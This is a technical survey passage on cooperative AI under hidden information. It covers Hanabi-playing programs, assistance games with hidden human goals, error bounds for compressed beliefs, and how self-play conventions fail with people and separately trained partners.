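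Other researchers used SPARTA to improve policies based on human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) started with a network that imitated people's Hanabi moves, and penalised the search for departing too far from the network's predictions. The resulting policy predicted human moves at least as well as the original network and scored much higher in self-play. High self-play scores don't show how well a program plays with people. To help measure this, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) released about 3,000 human games and a test with simulated human partners.

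The amount of hidden information has remained the main limitation. *SkyNet* (2026) describes search over public beliefs as effective but computationally heavy, and instead trains a network's internal memory to predict outcomes, without an explicit belief. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue that methods based on public information work only when little information is hidden. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego, a board game in which players conceal the identities of their pieces, has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements.

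Samuel Sokota was a lead author of the work on both CAPI and a newer system, Ataraxos. Unlike CAPI, Ataraxos doesn't choose prescriptions for every possible hand. It learns a policy through self-play and trains a second network to predict the hidden information from what one player can see. Before each move, it uses that network to sample possibilities for the hidden information, simulates the available actions and makes one small improvement to its policy for the current decision. Ataraxos beat the most successful human Stratego player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. It also set new records in Hanabi for every number of players from two to five. In the two-player game, it used about a hundredth of the computing power of the previous best method.

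Ataraxos resembles learned belief search, and its success suggests that sampling what a player might not know scales better than planning a response to everything the partner might know. The theorem of Nayyar and colleagues defines what an optimal team would do, but the strongest Hanabi program doesn't follow its construction step by step.

### Hidden cards and hidden goals

Hanabi has 10 million possible hands, far more than the twenty goals an assistance game might have, but its rules supply almost everything needed to form a belief about those hands. All players know the 50 cards in the deck, so they agree on which hands are possible and how likely each one is at the start. BAD uses the known deck for its 25 probabilities per card, and SPARTA uses it to enumerate hands. Learned belief search needs the true hands as training data, which the simulator can supply in any quantity. Players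 also see a hidden card as soon as someone plays or discards it, so a mistaken belief about it doesn't last.

Hanabi's deck determines which hands are possible and how likely each is before play, but a person's goals have no equivalent. A designer can list a set of recipes or buildings, but people may want something else, and the list doesn't provide prior probabilities. A network could perhaps learn to sample plausible goals, as it samples plausible hands. But training it the same way would require recording what people really wanted alongside what they did, and people may be unable to specify what they want completely.

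The belief update also requires a model of how people act on each goal. In self-play, this model is the program's own policy. But in the construction task in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot each see a different private view of the target, and the rules don't determine how the person will act on theirs.

If the true goal is missing from the list, more evidence won't help, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Suppose the person in the kitchen wants bread with tomato, while the helper considers only a meat sandwich and tomato soup. When the person begins with a tomato, the helper becomes certain that the person wants soup and adds meat.

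## How much value approximate common information loses

Researchers can compare Hanabi programs' scores with each other and with the maximum of 25. Assistance games usually have no such reference point, because nobody has computed the best policy. A designer who replaces the exact public belief with something smaller, as BAD did with its factorised belief, would therefore like a guarantee that limits how much reward the team can lose. Several such guarantees exist, but most don't rule out losing all the reward unless the errors are tiny or the task is short, and some rest on an assumption that assistance games violate.

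### What an approximate state has to preserve

Compressed common information can serve as an approximate state without resembling the public belief. *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kao and Subramanian, 2021) sets three conditions for it. The players must be able to update it from its previous value, the last prescriptions and the new common observation. It must also predict both the expected reward of every prescription and the next common observation almost as well as the full common information does.

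In the kitchen, the helper who saw bread assigned probability 8/11, or about 0.727, to the sandwich. Suppose the helper stores 0.7 instead. It then estimates that finishing a sandwich is worth 0.7 on average, which is 0.027 too low. If the person picks at random among the units they still need, the helper also estimates a 0.20 chance that a tomato comes next, when the true chance is 0.18. These errors do little harm in one step, but the helper carries them into its later beliefs.

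Four numbers limit the errors in the theorem. Each limit has to hold for every possible history.

| Number | What it limits | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_c$ | Expected reward, predicted from compressed common information | $\varepsilon_c$ |
| $\delta_c$ | Next common observation, predicted from compressed common information | $\delta_c/2$ |
| $\varepsilon_p$ | Expected reward, predicted from compressed private information | $\varepsilon_p/4$ |
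| $\delta_p$ | All players' next observations, predicted from compressed private information | $\delta_p/8$ |

Let $V$ be the best achievable value over a task of $T$ steps, $\check V$ the value that a planner computes from the compressed information, and $\bar R$ the largest possible reward per step. At the start of the task, the theorem gives

$$V-\check V\;\le\;\underbrace{T\varepsilon_c+T(T-1)\bar R\,\delta_c}_{\text{common}}\;+\;\underbrace{T\varepsilon_p+\tfrac{T(T-1)}{2}\big(\varepsilon_p+T\bar R\,\delta_p\big)}_{\text{private}} .$$

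Kao and Subramanian describe the loss as linear in the remaining time for common information and quadratic for private information, which is correct within a task of fixed length. But the task length $T$ also multiplies the prediction errors, so as the task gets longer, the loss grows with $T^2$ for common information and $T^3$ for private information.

Private compression loses more value because it restricts the prescriptions. A player has to act the same way in all situations with the same compressed description. Doing this for a single step can reduce the value by an amount proportional to the remaining time, and the players do it at every step.

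The table shows the largest loss the theorem allows if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each relevant error is 0.01.

| Steps | Most the team could earn | Loss from common compression | Loss from private compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.05 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 40.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 625 |

An assistance game can avoid the last column if the list of goals is short enough to leave θ uncompressed. A designer can shorten the list by merging goals, but only if they reward nearly the same actions. For example, if a designer merges sandwich and soup at even odds, finishing a sandwich has a predicted reward of 0.5, while the true reward is 1 or 0. An error of 0.5 requires $\varepsilon_p=2$, which exceeds the whole reward.

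Kao and Subramanian propose training neural networks to find good compressions. But a low average training error wouldn't establish the limits, because they have to hold in the worst case. The players in their model also observe the reward at every step, which an assistant often can't do.

### Planning from a sample of beliefs

A planner can also keep the exact belief but prepare plans for only some of its possible values, as point-based value iteration does. Malik and colleagues measure the density of the sample by ε, the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. They prove that the error in value is at most

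$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound has one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because a plan made for a neighbouring belief can be worse for the rest of the task, and a second because the planner can make the same kind of error at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, a team can earn a discounted total of at most 20, and the bound is 400ε.

| ε | Loss the bound allows | Share of the maximum |
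|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 100% |

With two goals and ε = 0.05, the bound guarantees nothing, even though the nearest sampled belief is never more than 2.5 percentage points away.

The bound is probably far too pessimistic for easy games. In the kitchen games where the planner of Malik and colleagues reached the best score of 0.9025, the bound at γ = 0.95 guarantees a score above zero only if ε is below 0.0023. When they increased the number of recipes to four, the planner reached 0.679 in an hour, compared with 0.451 for the standard method.

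More goals make a fixed density much harder to achieve. The beliefs over $n$ goals fill a region with $n-1$ dimensions, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. If ε is halved, each sampled belief covers a volume $2^{n-1}$ times smaller. Comparing these volumes with the whole region shows that the number of samples $N$ must satisfy

$$N\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\Big)^{n-1}.$$

For ε = 0.01, this is at least 50 beliefs for two goals, about 300 million for six and $10^{32}$ for twenty.

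These figures are for covering every possible belief, but ε depends only on the reachable ones. If the human follows deterministic prescriptions, each action rules out some goals and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Every reachable belief is then the prior restricted to a subset of the goals, and there are at most $2^n-1$ such subsets. A kitchen with two recipes has at most three reachable beliefs, and a game with twenty goals has at most about a million. The planner could include all of them and bring ε down to zero. Their number still grows exponentially with the number of goals, but it is manageable for many more goals than covering every possible belief would be. This advantage disappears if the human makes occasional mistakes, because actions then shift the probabilities by many different amounts without ruling out any goals.

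### Shortening or summarising the record

In *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, Sang and Maheshwari (2026) study games that never end, in which the players may have different rewards. They keep only the last $\ell$ entries of the common record and of each player's private record. Their guarantee requires that, as $\ell$ grows, beliefs computed from the recent entries approach those computed from the full records, and that dropping old private entries has less and less effect on predictions of what becomes public.

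Under these conditions, an equilibrium of the shortened game is nearly an equilibrium of the original. No player can gain more by changing policy alone than

$$\frac{2\bar R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[4f(\ell)+4\gamma\, g(\ell)+\max_i f_i(\ell)\Big],$$

where $f$ limits the error in the public belief, $f_i$ the error in player $i$'s private belief, and $g$ the error in predicting new public information. In an example that Sang and Maheshwari work out, $f$ and $f_i$ are both $\alpha^\ell$ and $g$ is zero. With α = 1/2, γ = 0.95 and $\bar R=1$, twelve entries bring the possible gain just below 1. If each public entry has four possible values, the shortened game has about 17 million public states. They give no running time for solving it. In a team, an equilibrium may also be a poor one, like the pair in the first section who both choose A.

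Forgetting old evidence works better when the hidden state keeps changing, but the person's goal, θ, stays the same. In the worked example, α is below 1 only if different hidden states today lead to similar predictions for tomorrow. For a fixed goal, α is at least 1, and lengthening the window doesn't reduce the formula's value. In the kitchen example, a person who wants a sandwich may signal it by waiting, which leaves no trace on the counter. In a longer task, the helper would lose this evidence once the waiting step dropped out of the window, and the person might have no reason to repeat it.

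A summary that the players update at each step can retain an old signal. Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, give the players a finite set of such summaries and improve their policies by gradient steps. Part of their bound on the average gain from changing policy alone shrinks with the number of steps. The rest depends on $d$, the largest total variation distance (half the sum of absolute differences) between the belief given the full common record and the belief given the summary. For $n$ players, that part is

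$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,\bar R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{d^2+\frac{3Mn}{a(1-\gamma)}\,d}\,.$$

$M$ is large if the players seldom reach some situations, and $a$ is small if they seldom choose the best actions. Even if both equal 1, their most favourable value, the bound for two players with γ = 0.95 falls below the maximum reward of 20 only when $d$ is about 0.001 or less. In tests on small benchmark games, players with finite memory did better than players using only the current observation. The tests used neural networks and a different learning algorithm from the one in the theorem.

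### Learning what to communicate

In Liu, You and Zhang (2026), *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, a team decides at each step what to share, pays for sharing it, and then acts. Splitting each step into communication and action doubles the horizon from $H$ to $\bar H=2H$. If the compressed common information predicts rewards with error $\varepsilon_r$ and new common information with error $\varepsilon_z$, the team loses at most

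$$2\bar H\varepsilon_r+\bar H^2\varepsilon_z .$$

With both errors at 0.01, this is 4.4 out of 10 for a ten-step task, and it exceeds the whole reward at 25 steps.

The running time is the number of compressed common records multiplied by a polynomial in the other sizes. Liu and colleagues prove that this total is quasi-polynomial for several patterns of sharing, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. This is a strong result for Dec-POMDPs, but it relies on several assumptions that an assistance game doesn't fully meet.

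| Assumption | In an assistance game |
|---|---|
| The players' combined observations distinguish different beliefs about the state | Holds, because the human sees θ |
| This remains true if any one player's observations are left out | Fails without the human, because the assistant's observations don't depend on θ |
| Each player knows what was known to anyone who influenced them | Fails, because the human influences the assistant and knows θ |
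| Decisions about what to share depend only on common information | Fails if the human chooses signals according to θ |
| The planner can find the best prescriptions for one step in polynomial time | Depends on the game |

Liu and colleagues show that dropping any of the three assumptions that fail here makes the general problem NP-hard or PSPACE-hard. Allowing signals to depend on private information is enough for NP-hardness. The quasi-polynomial guarantee therefore doesn't cover assistance games, though particular games may still be tractable.

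Their experiments also show a gap between the guarantee and the policies the algorithm found. On a small grid task with ten steps, teams earned a reward of 0.73 with no extra sharing and 1.03, after subtracting penalties, when the penalty for sharing was small. Teams that shared everything without penalty earned only 0.15. Sharing information without penalty can't lower the best achievable reward, so the algorithm must have missed much better policies in that case.

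### Beliefs that depend on the human's policy

Sang and Maheshwari assume that public beliefs don't depend on strategies, and Liu and colleagues use their conditions to derive this property. Formally, if a common record $c$ can occur under two sets of policies $g$ and $g'$, then

$$\Pr(s,p\mid c,g)=\Pr(s,p\mid c,g')$$

for every state $s$ and all private information $p$. A planner can then compute the belief from the record alone, without considering all the past policies that might have produced it.

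This assumption does not hold in the building game, because the same block at the side can leave the belief in structure X at 0.3 or raise it to 1, depending on the human's prescription.

The same argument works for any assistance game in which two goals are possible and the human has at least two actions. The assistant learns nothing from an action that the human's policy takes for both goals, but it learns the goal if the policy takes that action for only one of them. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if players never forget their own information and actions, their beliefs can be strategy-independent only if each player knows what was known to everyone who influenced that player. This leads to the same conclusion for assistance games, because the assistant would have to know θ already.

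A designer can restore the assumption by fixing the human's policy in advance, which turns the game into an ordinary POMDP. But then the human no longer adapts to how the assistant interprets them.

Nayyar and colleagues' theorem holds without the assumption, because it conditions the public belief on past prescriptions as well as the record. Kao and Subramanian also include the prescriptions in their update, so their bound can apply to a human who signals, provided both players know which prescriptions are in use.

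### Learning to match the best pair of policies

Two players who haven't agreed on prescriptions could still learn to work together over many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this in the repeated game from the first section, where the human has a new goal each round. Their measure, assistance regret, compares the players' total reward over $T$ rounds with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same goals:

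$$\alpha\,\max_{\pi^H,\pi^A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H,\pi^A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a^H_t,a^A_t;\theta_t).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average reward per round eventually reaches at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best pair's. Their algorithms achieve this for $\alpha=1-1/e$ in time polynomial in the numbers of goals, actions and rounds. This value of $\alpha$ is the 63 per cent limit from the first section, which no efficient algorithm can exceed unless RP = NP.

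The fraction comes from how a planner can choose the assistant's replies. Adding a good reply helps less if one already chosen covers the same goals. Problems with diminishing returns like this have an easier version in which the planner may choose fractions of replies. Suppose there are five signals, and for each one the fractional plan gives a weight of 1/5 to a reply that satisfies a certain goal. The weights sum to 1, so the plan counts the goal as fully satisfied. If the planner then draws one reply for each signal independently, using the weights as probabilities, the chance that at least one reply satisfies the goal is $1-(4/5)^5$, or about 67 per cent. With $n$ signals and weights of $1/n$, this probability falls towards $1-1/e$ as $n$ grows.

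The assistant runs a standard learning algorithm separately for each human action and uses the rewards to find good replies. It needs to know only its own actions and the reward after each round, but in most assistance games the assistant never sees the reward.

The human has to do much more. In each round, they feed all the past goals into a planning algorithm that computes a policy for both players, then follow the human half. With twenty actions on each side, the algorithm samples from a probability distribution over vectors of 400 weights. It rarely changes its plan, so that the assistant has time to learn the matching replies. A convention can form this way without prior agreement, but a person couldn't do these calculations unaided.

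With no agreement beforehand, regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. It grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$ if the players agree in advance on a code that maps sequences of human actions to assistant policies, and on a random sequence that signals a change of plan. To change the assistant's policy, the human plays the random sequence and then the code for the new policy. If each player has twenty actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the signal takes ten rounds and the code takes twenty. During those rounds, the human chooses actions without regard to the current goal.

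Without constant and logarithmic factors, the two regret bounds for twenty actions on each side are about $400\,T^{3/4}$ and $800\,T^{1/2}$. The bound on average regret per round falls below 1, the largest possible reward, after about 26 billion rounds in the first case and 640,000 in the second. The algorithms may learn faster in practice, but the bounds don't guarantee it.

The guarantee also requires the sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins, so the goals may change in any way that doesn't depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning can fail otherwise. With twenty goals and nineteen signals, an opponent who picks each goal after studying the past rounds can hold the players to an average reward of 0.5. The best fixed pair would have earned at least 0.95, so the players get less than 63 per cent of its reward. What people ask for next often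 depends on what the assistant has just done, even though they aren't opponents.

In a long task, unlike in this repeated game, the goal stays the same, each action changes what is possible later, and the assistant has to decide how much to do before it knows more. A mistake in the repeated game affects only one round, and the next round starts afresh. Treating a whole task as a single round, with each complete plan as an action, would make the running time depend on the number of plans, which is already in the trillions for three steps in the kitchen. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long tasks with a fixed goal as an open problem.

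## Conventions that agents form with copies of themselves and people do not share

Programs that train together by self-play also develop a shared code without agreeing on one beforehand. But the code depends on chance events during training, so it can fail with a person or a separately trained program.

### How a code forms

Consider a version of the two-button game with unmarked buttons. A person wants tea or coffee, with equal probability, and presses the left or the right button. The assistant then makes one of the drinks, and both score 1 if it is the right one. Let $x$ be the probability that the person presses left when they want tea, minus the same probability when they want coffee. Let $y$ be the probability that the assistant makes tea after left, minus the same probability after right. The average reward is

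$$J=\tfrac12\,(1+xy).$$

Both players start by choosing at random, so $x$ and $y$ are 0 and they score 1/2. Neither can raise the score alone. But they learn from a limited number of practice games, so a small correlation will appear by chance. Suppose the person presses left 51 per cent of the time when they want tea and 49 per cent when they want coffee. The public belief in tea after a left press is now 0.51, so the assistant scores slightly more by making tea. Once the assistant makes tea more often after a left press, the person gains by pressing left for tea more consistently. Under gradient ascent, $x$ grows at a rate proportional to $y$, and $y$ at a rate proportional to $x$, so the bias grows until both equal 1.

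If $x+y$ starts below zero, $x$ and $y$ both end at −1, and left means coffee. Either code earns the full reward of 1. If the person uses one code and the assistant uses the other, $xy=-1$ and they score 0. Partners from separate training runs have matching codes half the time, so they average 1/2, the same as they could get by ignoring the buttons. The colour hints that BAD used for the newest card are also such a code, since nothing in the rules of Hanabi favours one colour over another.

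### From self-play to cross-play

Researchers measure the problem by cross-play, in which a program plays with a partner trained separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formula for two pairs of policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, where the superscript is the player's seat:

$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\tfrac12\big[J(\pi_1^1,\pi_2^2)+J(\pi_2^1,\pi_1^2)\big].$$

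Hanabi agents can score far lower with other agents than with copies of themselves. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) compared twelve versions of SAD, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, the first agent used a certain colour hint to signal that its partner should discard its first card, but the partner responded by playing its second.

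### Training for a partner who may relabel the game

Other-Play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed, uses the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping the two unmarked buttons. Instead of maximising the self-play score, Other-Play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

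where $\phi$ is a symmetry drawn at random. In the two-button game, the swap changes the sign of $y$. The average of $\tfrac12(1+xy)$ and $\tfrac12(1-xy)$ is 1/2 whatever the players do, so there is no reward for learning a code.

In a game with ten levers, two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but two agents trained separately would match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the tenth lever, the only one a stranger can identify from the rules, and score 0.9.

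Hanabi has 120 colour symmetries, one for each way to rearrange the five colours. During training, each player sees its own random relabelling of the colours, so a rule that gives red a special meaning doesn't work. Hu and colleagues also tested an auxiliary task in which the network learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
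| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play program and one with a self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play program, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent of games. The self-play program had played fairly well with programs that differed from it only in their random seeds, scoring 20.99 in cross-play. Good cross-play between near-copies is therefore weak evidence that a program can play with people.

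Other-Play prevents only codes that treat interchangeable options differently. One program in the tests hinted any colour to ask its partner to play the fifth card. This rule is as arbitrary as the codes Other-Play prevents, but relabelling the colours does not change it because it treats them all alike. Other-Play also needs a list of the symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) replaces the 120 colour rearrangements with 11 transformations from a broader class, which only have to preserve the expected score of good policies.

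Wolski and colleagues tested whether small programming choices undermine Other-Play. They trained agents with 22 implementations in Yokai, another cooperative game, and kept the 11 implementations whose agents played competently. In cross-play, partners from the same implementation averaged 4.89, and partners from different ones averaged 4.85. If two companies use the same training method, their agents may therefore lose little from differences in code, but this result comes from one game and one method.

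A simpler remedy is to reward randomness during training. In the two-button game, if the players receive a bonus of α for each unit of entropy in their choices and both have a small bias of size $x$, they gain $x^2/2$ in reward and lose about $\alpha x^2$ in bonus. The bias therefore dies out when α is above 1/2. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, proved that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold, above which idealised training leads to the same policy from any starting point. In practice, they trained with a large bonus and then made the programs always take their most probable action. In Hanabi, ordinary self-play modified in this way beat all the specialised methods in cross-play. In Yokai, however, a bonus large enough to make every training run agree produced very poor players.

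### Interpreting past actions by a fixed policy

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, prevent arbitrary codes by controlling how players interpret each other. They choose a base policy $\pi_0$ and train a new policy $\pi_1$ as if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ until now and will follow $\pi_1$ from now on. Let $h$ be the full history of the game, including what is hidden, and $h^i$ the part that player $i$ has seen. The player's belief is

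$$\mathcal B_{\pi_0}(h\mid h^i)=\Pr(h\mid h^i,\pi_0),$$

and the value of an action is

$$Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid h^i)=\mathbb E_{h\sim\mathcal B_{\pi_0}(\cdot\mid h^i)}\big[R(s,a)+V^{\pi_1}(h')\big],$$

where $s$ is the current state and $h'$ the history after the action. The new policy chooses by the Boltzmann rule, $\pi_1(a\mid h^i)\propto\exp(\beta\,Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid h^i))$.

If $\pi_0$ picks actions at random, a player's choice carries no information about what that player knows. The belief then changes only through facts the game itself reveals, such as the literal content of a hint in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues call a policy grounded if it uses only such facts.

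For a given $\pi_0$ and β, there is exactly one $\pi_1$. The beliefs depend on $\pi_0$, which is fixed, so the values at the last move are fixed too. Those values determine the policy at that move, which determines the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start. This avoids the circularity that Fisac and colleagues faced when the belief depended on the policy they were computing. The argument requires the players to move in turn, so if they act simultaneously, a designer must first put their moves in some order, and the order can affect the result.

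In training, a separate network samples hidden cards that fit the history under $\pi_0$. The program tries its action in a simulated game with these cards, simulates the partner's reply and learns from the resulting rewards. It can't use the hidden cards from the actual game because they are correlated with the partner's earlier choices, and codes develop from that correlation.

Hu and colleagues illustrate off-belief learning with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Agents trained by self-play used the bulb, which earned 10 points with a partner who shared their convention and lost 10 with a mismatched one. Agents trained by off-belief learning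 from a random base policy removed the barrier and earned 5 points with every partner.

### Conventions in a set order

The trained policy can serve as the base for another round. The second level interprets actions as those of the first, the third as those of the second, and so on. For the building game, with a prior of 0.3 for structure X, a random base and β = 5, the equations give:

| Level | Belief in X after a block at the side | Assistant then builds X | People who start at the side: want X | want L | Average score |
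|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 12% | 64% | 39% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 30% | 82% | 20% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 80% | 98% | 2% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 99% | 99% | 1% | 0.98 |

At level 1 the assistant learns nothing from the first block and usually builds L. As in the method of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, its occasional mistakes still create a small difference between the first moves of people who want X and people who want L. The next level's assistant treats this difference as evidence, which makes it larger. Every training run should find the same convention, because the difference comes from the rules. The two-button game has no such difference, and every level scores 1/2.

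At β = 20, where mistakes are rarer, the belief at level 2 is still only 0.301. Off-belief learning is closely related to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method. If off-belief learning started from their literal human H0 instead of random actions, its first level would roughly pair the pedagogic human H2 with the literal assistant R1, and its second-level assistant would be close to R3.

Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi programs at four levels. They tested each program in self-play, in cross-play, and with a clone, a network that imitates people's moves in games from an online platform.

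| Program | Self-play | Cross-play | With the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scored nearly 21 without any conventions, and even it did better with the clone than Other-Play did. By level 4, the self-play score matched Other-Play's, and separately trained copies lost only a third of a point.

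Partners at different levels can still misread each other. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) paired level 1 with level 5 and measured an average of 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scored with a copy of itself. Level 5 expects a colour hint to mark a playable card. When it played the hinted card immediately after a hint from level 1, the play failed 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent in self-play.

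### Which conventions people share with these programs

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compares people's conventions with those of programs. For each card played, it calculates the probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. In 425 games from hanab.live, a site for experienced players, the literal probability of failure averaged 31.4 per cent, but 5.3 per cent of plays failed, a gap of 26 percentage points. For off-belief learning, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. A gap can also arise without a shared code if a partner tends to hint at playable cards.

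Fukushima and Puphal broke the gap down by situation. When players play a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the gap is 41 points for people and 40 for level 5. But people also use a hint about one card to get their partner to play a different one, which the hanab.live community calls a finesse. When people played a card that had received no hint, right after a colour hint about another card, the literal probability of failure was 69.6 per cent and the actual rate was 5.7 per cent. None of the five levels learned the finesse. The community publishes its conventions and teaches them to new players, so people didn't discover the finesse by reasoning about strangers either.

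Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed less coordinated play, in games between 228 people and three older programs. One program, Full, treats people's hints as signals to play or discard. Its plays failed 15.4 per cent of the time, whereas the literal content of the hints predicted a failure rate of 32.3 per cent. If Full used only what it had seen in the game, people's hints must have carried more than their literal content. People need not have intended to teach the program, because they may simply prefer to mention useful cards.

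People also read intentions into hints. With Full, they played cards that had a 38.5 per cent chance of failing if the hints were taken literally, but only 14.4 per cent of these plays failed. They took similar risks with a program that gave informative hints without basing them on what it wanted the person to do, and 34.4 per cent of those plays failed.

### A benchmark with simulated human partners

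Testing every new program with people is slow and expensive, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides simulated partners, called human proxies. The proxies began as networks trained to imitate the moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The two-player imitators scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of self-play games because they could not handle unfamiliar situations. Further training by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices, reduced zero scores to 0.1 per cent or less and raised their average scores to 22.55 and 22.97. The two proxies still predicted 63 per cent of people's moves in unseen games, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the imitators they came from.

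The researchers keep the proxies and most of the data private so nobody can train on the test. They released 3,079 games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. An entrant registers an experiment, then plays 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet. The table shows the first two-player results.

| Method | Human games used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
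| Best response to an imitator | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Training with a varied population of programs | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then penalised self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the community's conventions in its prompt | None | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | None | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

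Off-belief learning won without any human data. Other-Play's median of 19 is far above its mean, so it often played well but sometimes failed badly. Imitation alone predicted people's moves better than the other methods did but played worst with the proxies. A best response to an imitator of the entire private dataset scored 22.59, but the proxies came from the same data, so it had in effect trained with the partners it was tested on. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 that had no special training for Hanabi and played only 100 games, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

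Nobody had tested the proxies with people when the benchmark appeared. The proxies also imitate a community that teaches its members a system of conventions, and people outside that community may play differently.

### Predicting a partner who is out of sight

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested their method with people in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. In their cooperative kitchen game, two players prepare burritos, and each sees only the 7 × 7 squares around their own character. The method, PIP, estimates where an unseen partner is and what the partner will do next. It learns to do this in simulation, where the true positions and actions are available as training labels, and practises with a wide range of artificial partners.

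The 66 participants played one 120-second game with each of three programs, in random order and without knowing which was which. They averaged 476.0 points with PIP, compared with 370.4 with GOAT and 355.7 with GAMMA, two earlier methods that also train with artificial partners, and 48 of them liked PIP best. The differences are too large to be due to chance, but the experiment compared whole programs, so it doesn't show how much the estimates contributed. In tests with artificial partners in one kitchen, PIP scored 249.0 with its estimates and 181.6 without them.

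The study is useful evidence about working with strangers, but only indirect evidence about assistance games. The orders appear on the screen, so the human partner has no secret goal, and PIP has to infer only the partner's position and behaviour. PIP's belief is also private. The partner doesn't have to know about it or reproduce it, so PIP's success with people doesn't test a public belief. Yang and colleagues didn't include Other-Play or off-belief learning in the test with people.

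### What an assistance game loses without arbitrary codes

In Hanabi, a team can give up arbitrary codes with almost no loss in score. Level 4 of off-belief learning scores about as well in self-play as SAD, and giving up conventions altogether lowers the score by only about 3 points. But Hanabi's rules guarantee that hints are true, while an assistance game has no move that reveals θ by rule. A grounded assistant therefore learns nothing about the goal and has to act on its prior, which scores at most 0.7 in the building game and 1/2 in the two-button game. The assistant has to interpret the person's actions using some model of people, and a random base policy is a poor starting model.

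How much reward the team can recover depends on whether the actions have different consequences. In the building game, four levels of off-belief learning recover nearly all of it. The kitchen's waiting signal also has a basis in the rules. When the actions are interchangeable, as with the unmarked buttons or the two demonstration routes in Hadfield-Menell's lava example, reasoning from the rules cannot recover the loss.

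People often have information that the formal game leaves out, such as the colours in Fisac and colleagues' version of the two-button game. Other-Play would discard a convention based on colour if the designer listed the two buttons as interchangeable, because its symmetries do not account for what labels mean to people. A designer can avoid this loss by marking the buttons or letting the person speak.

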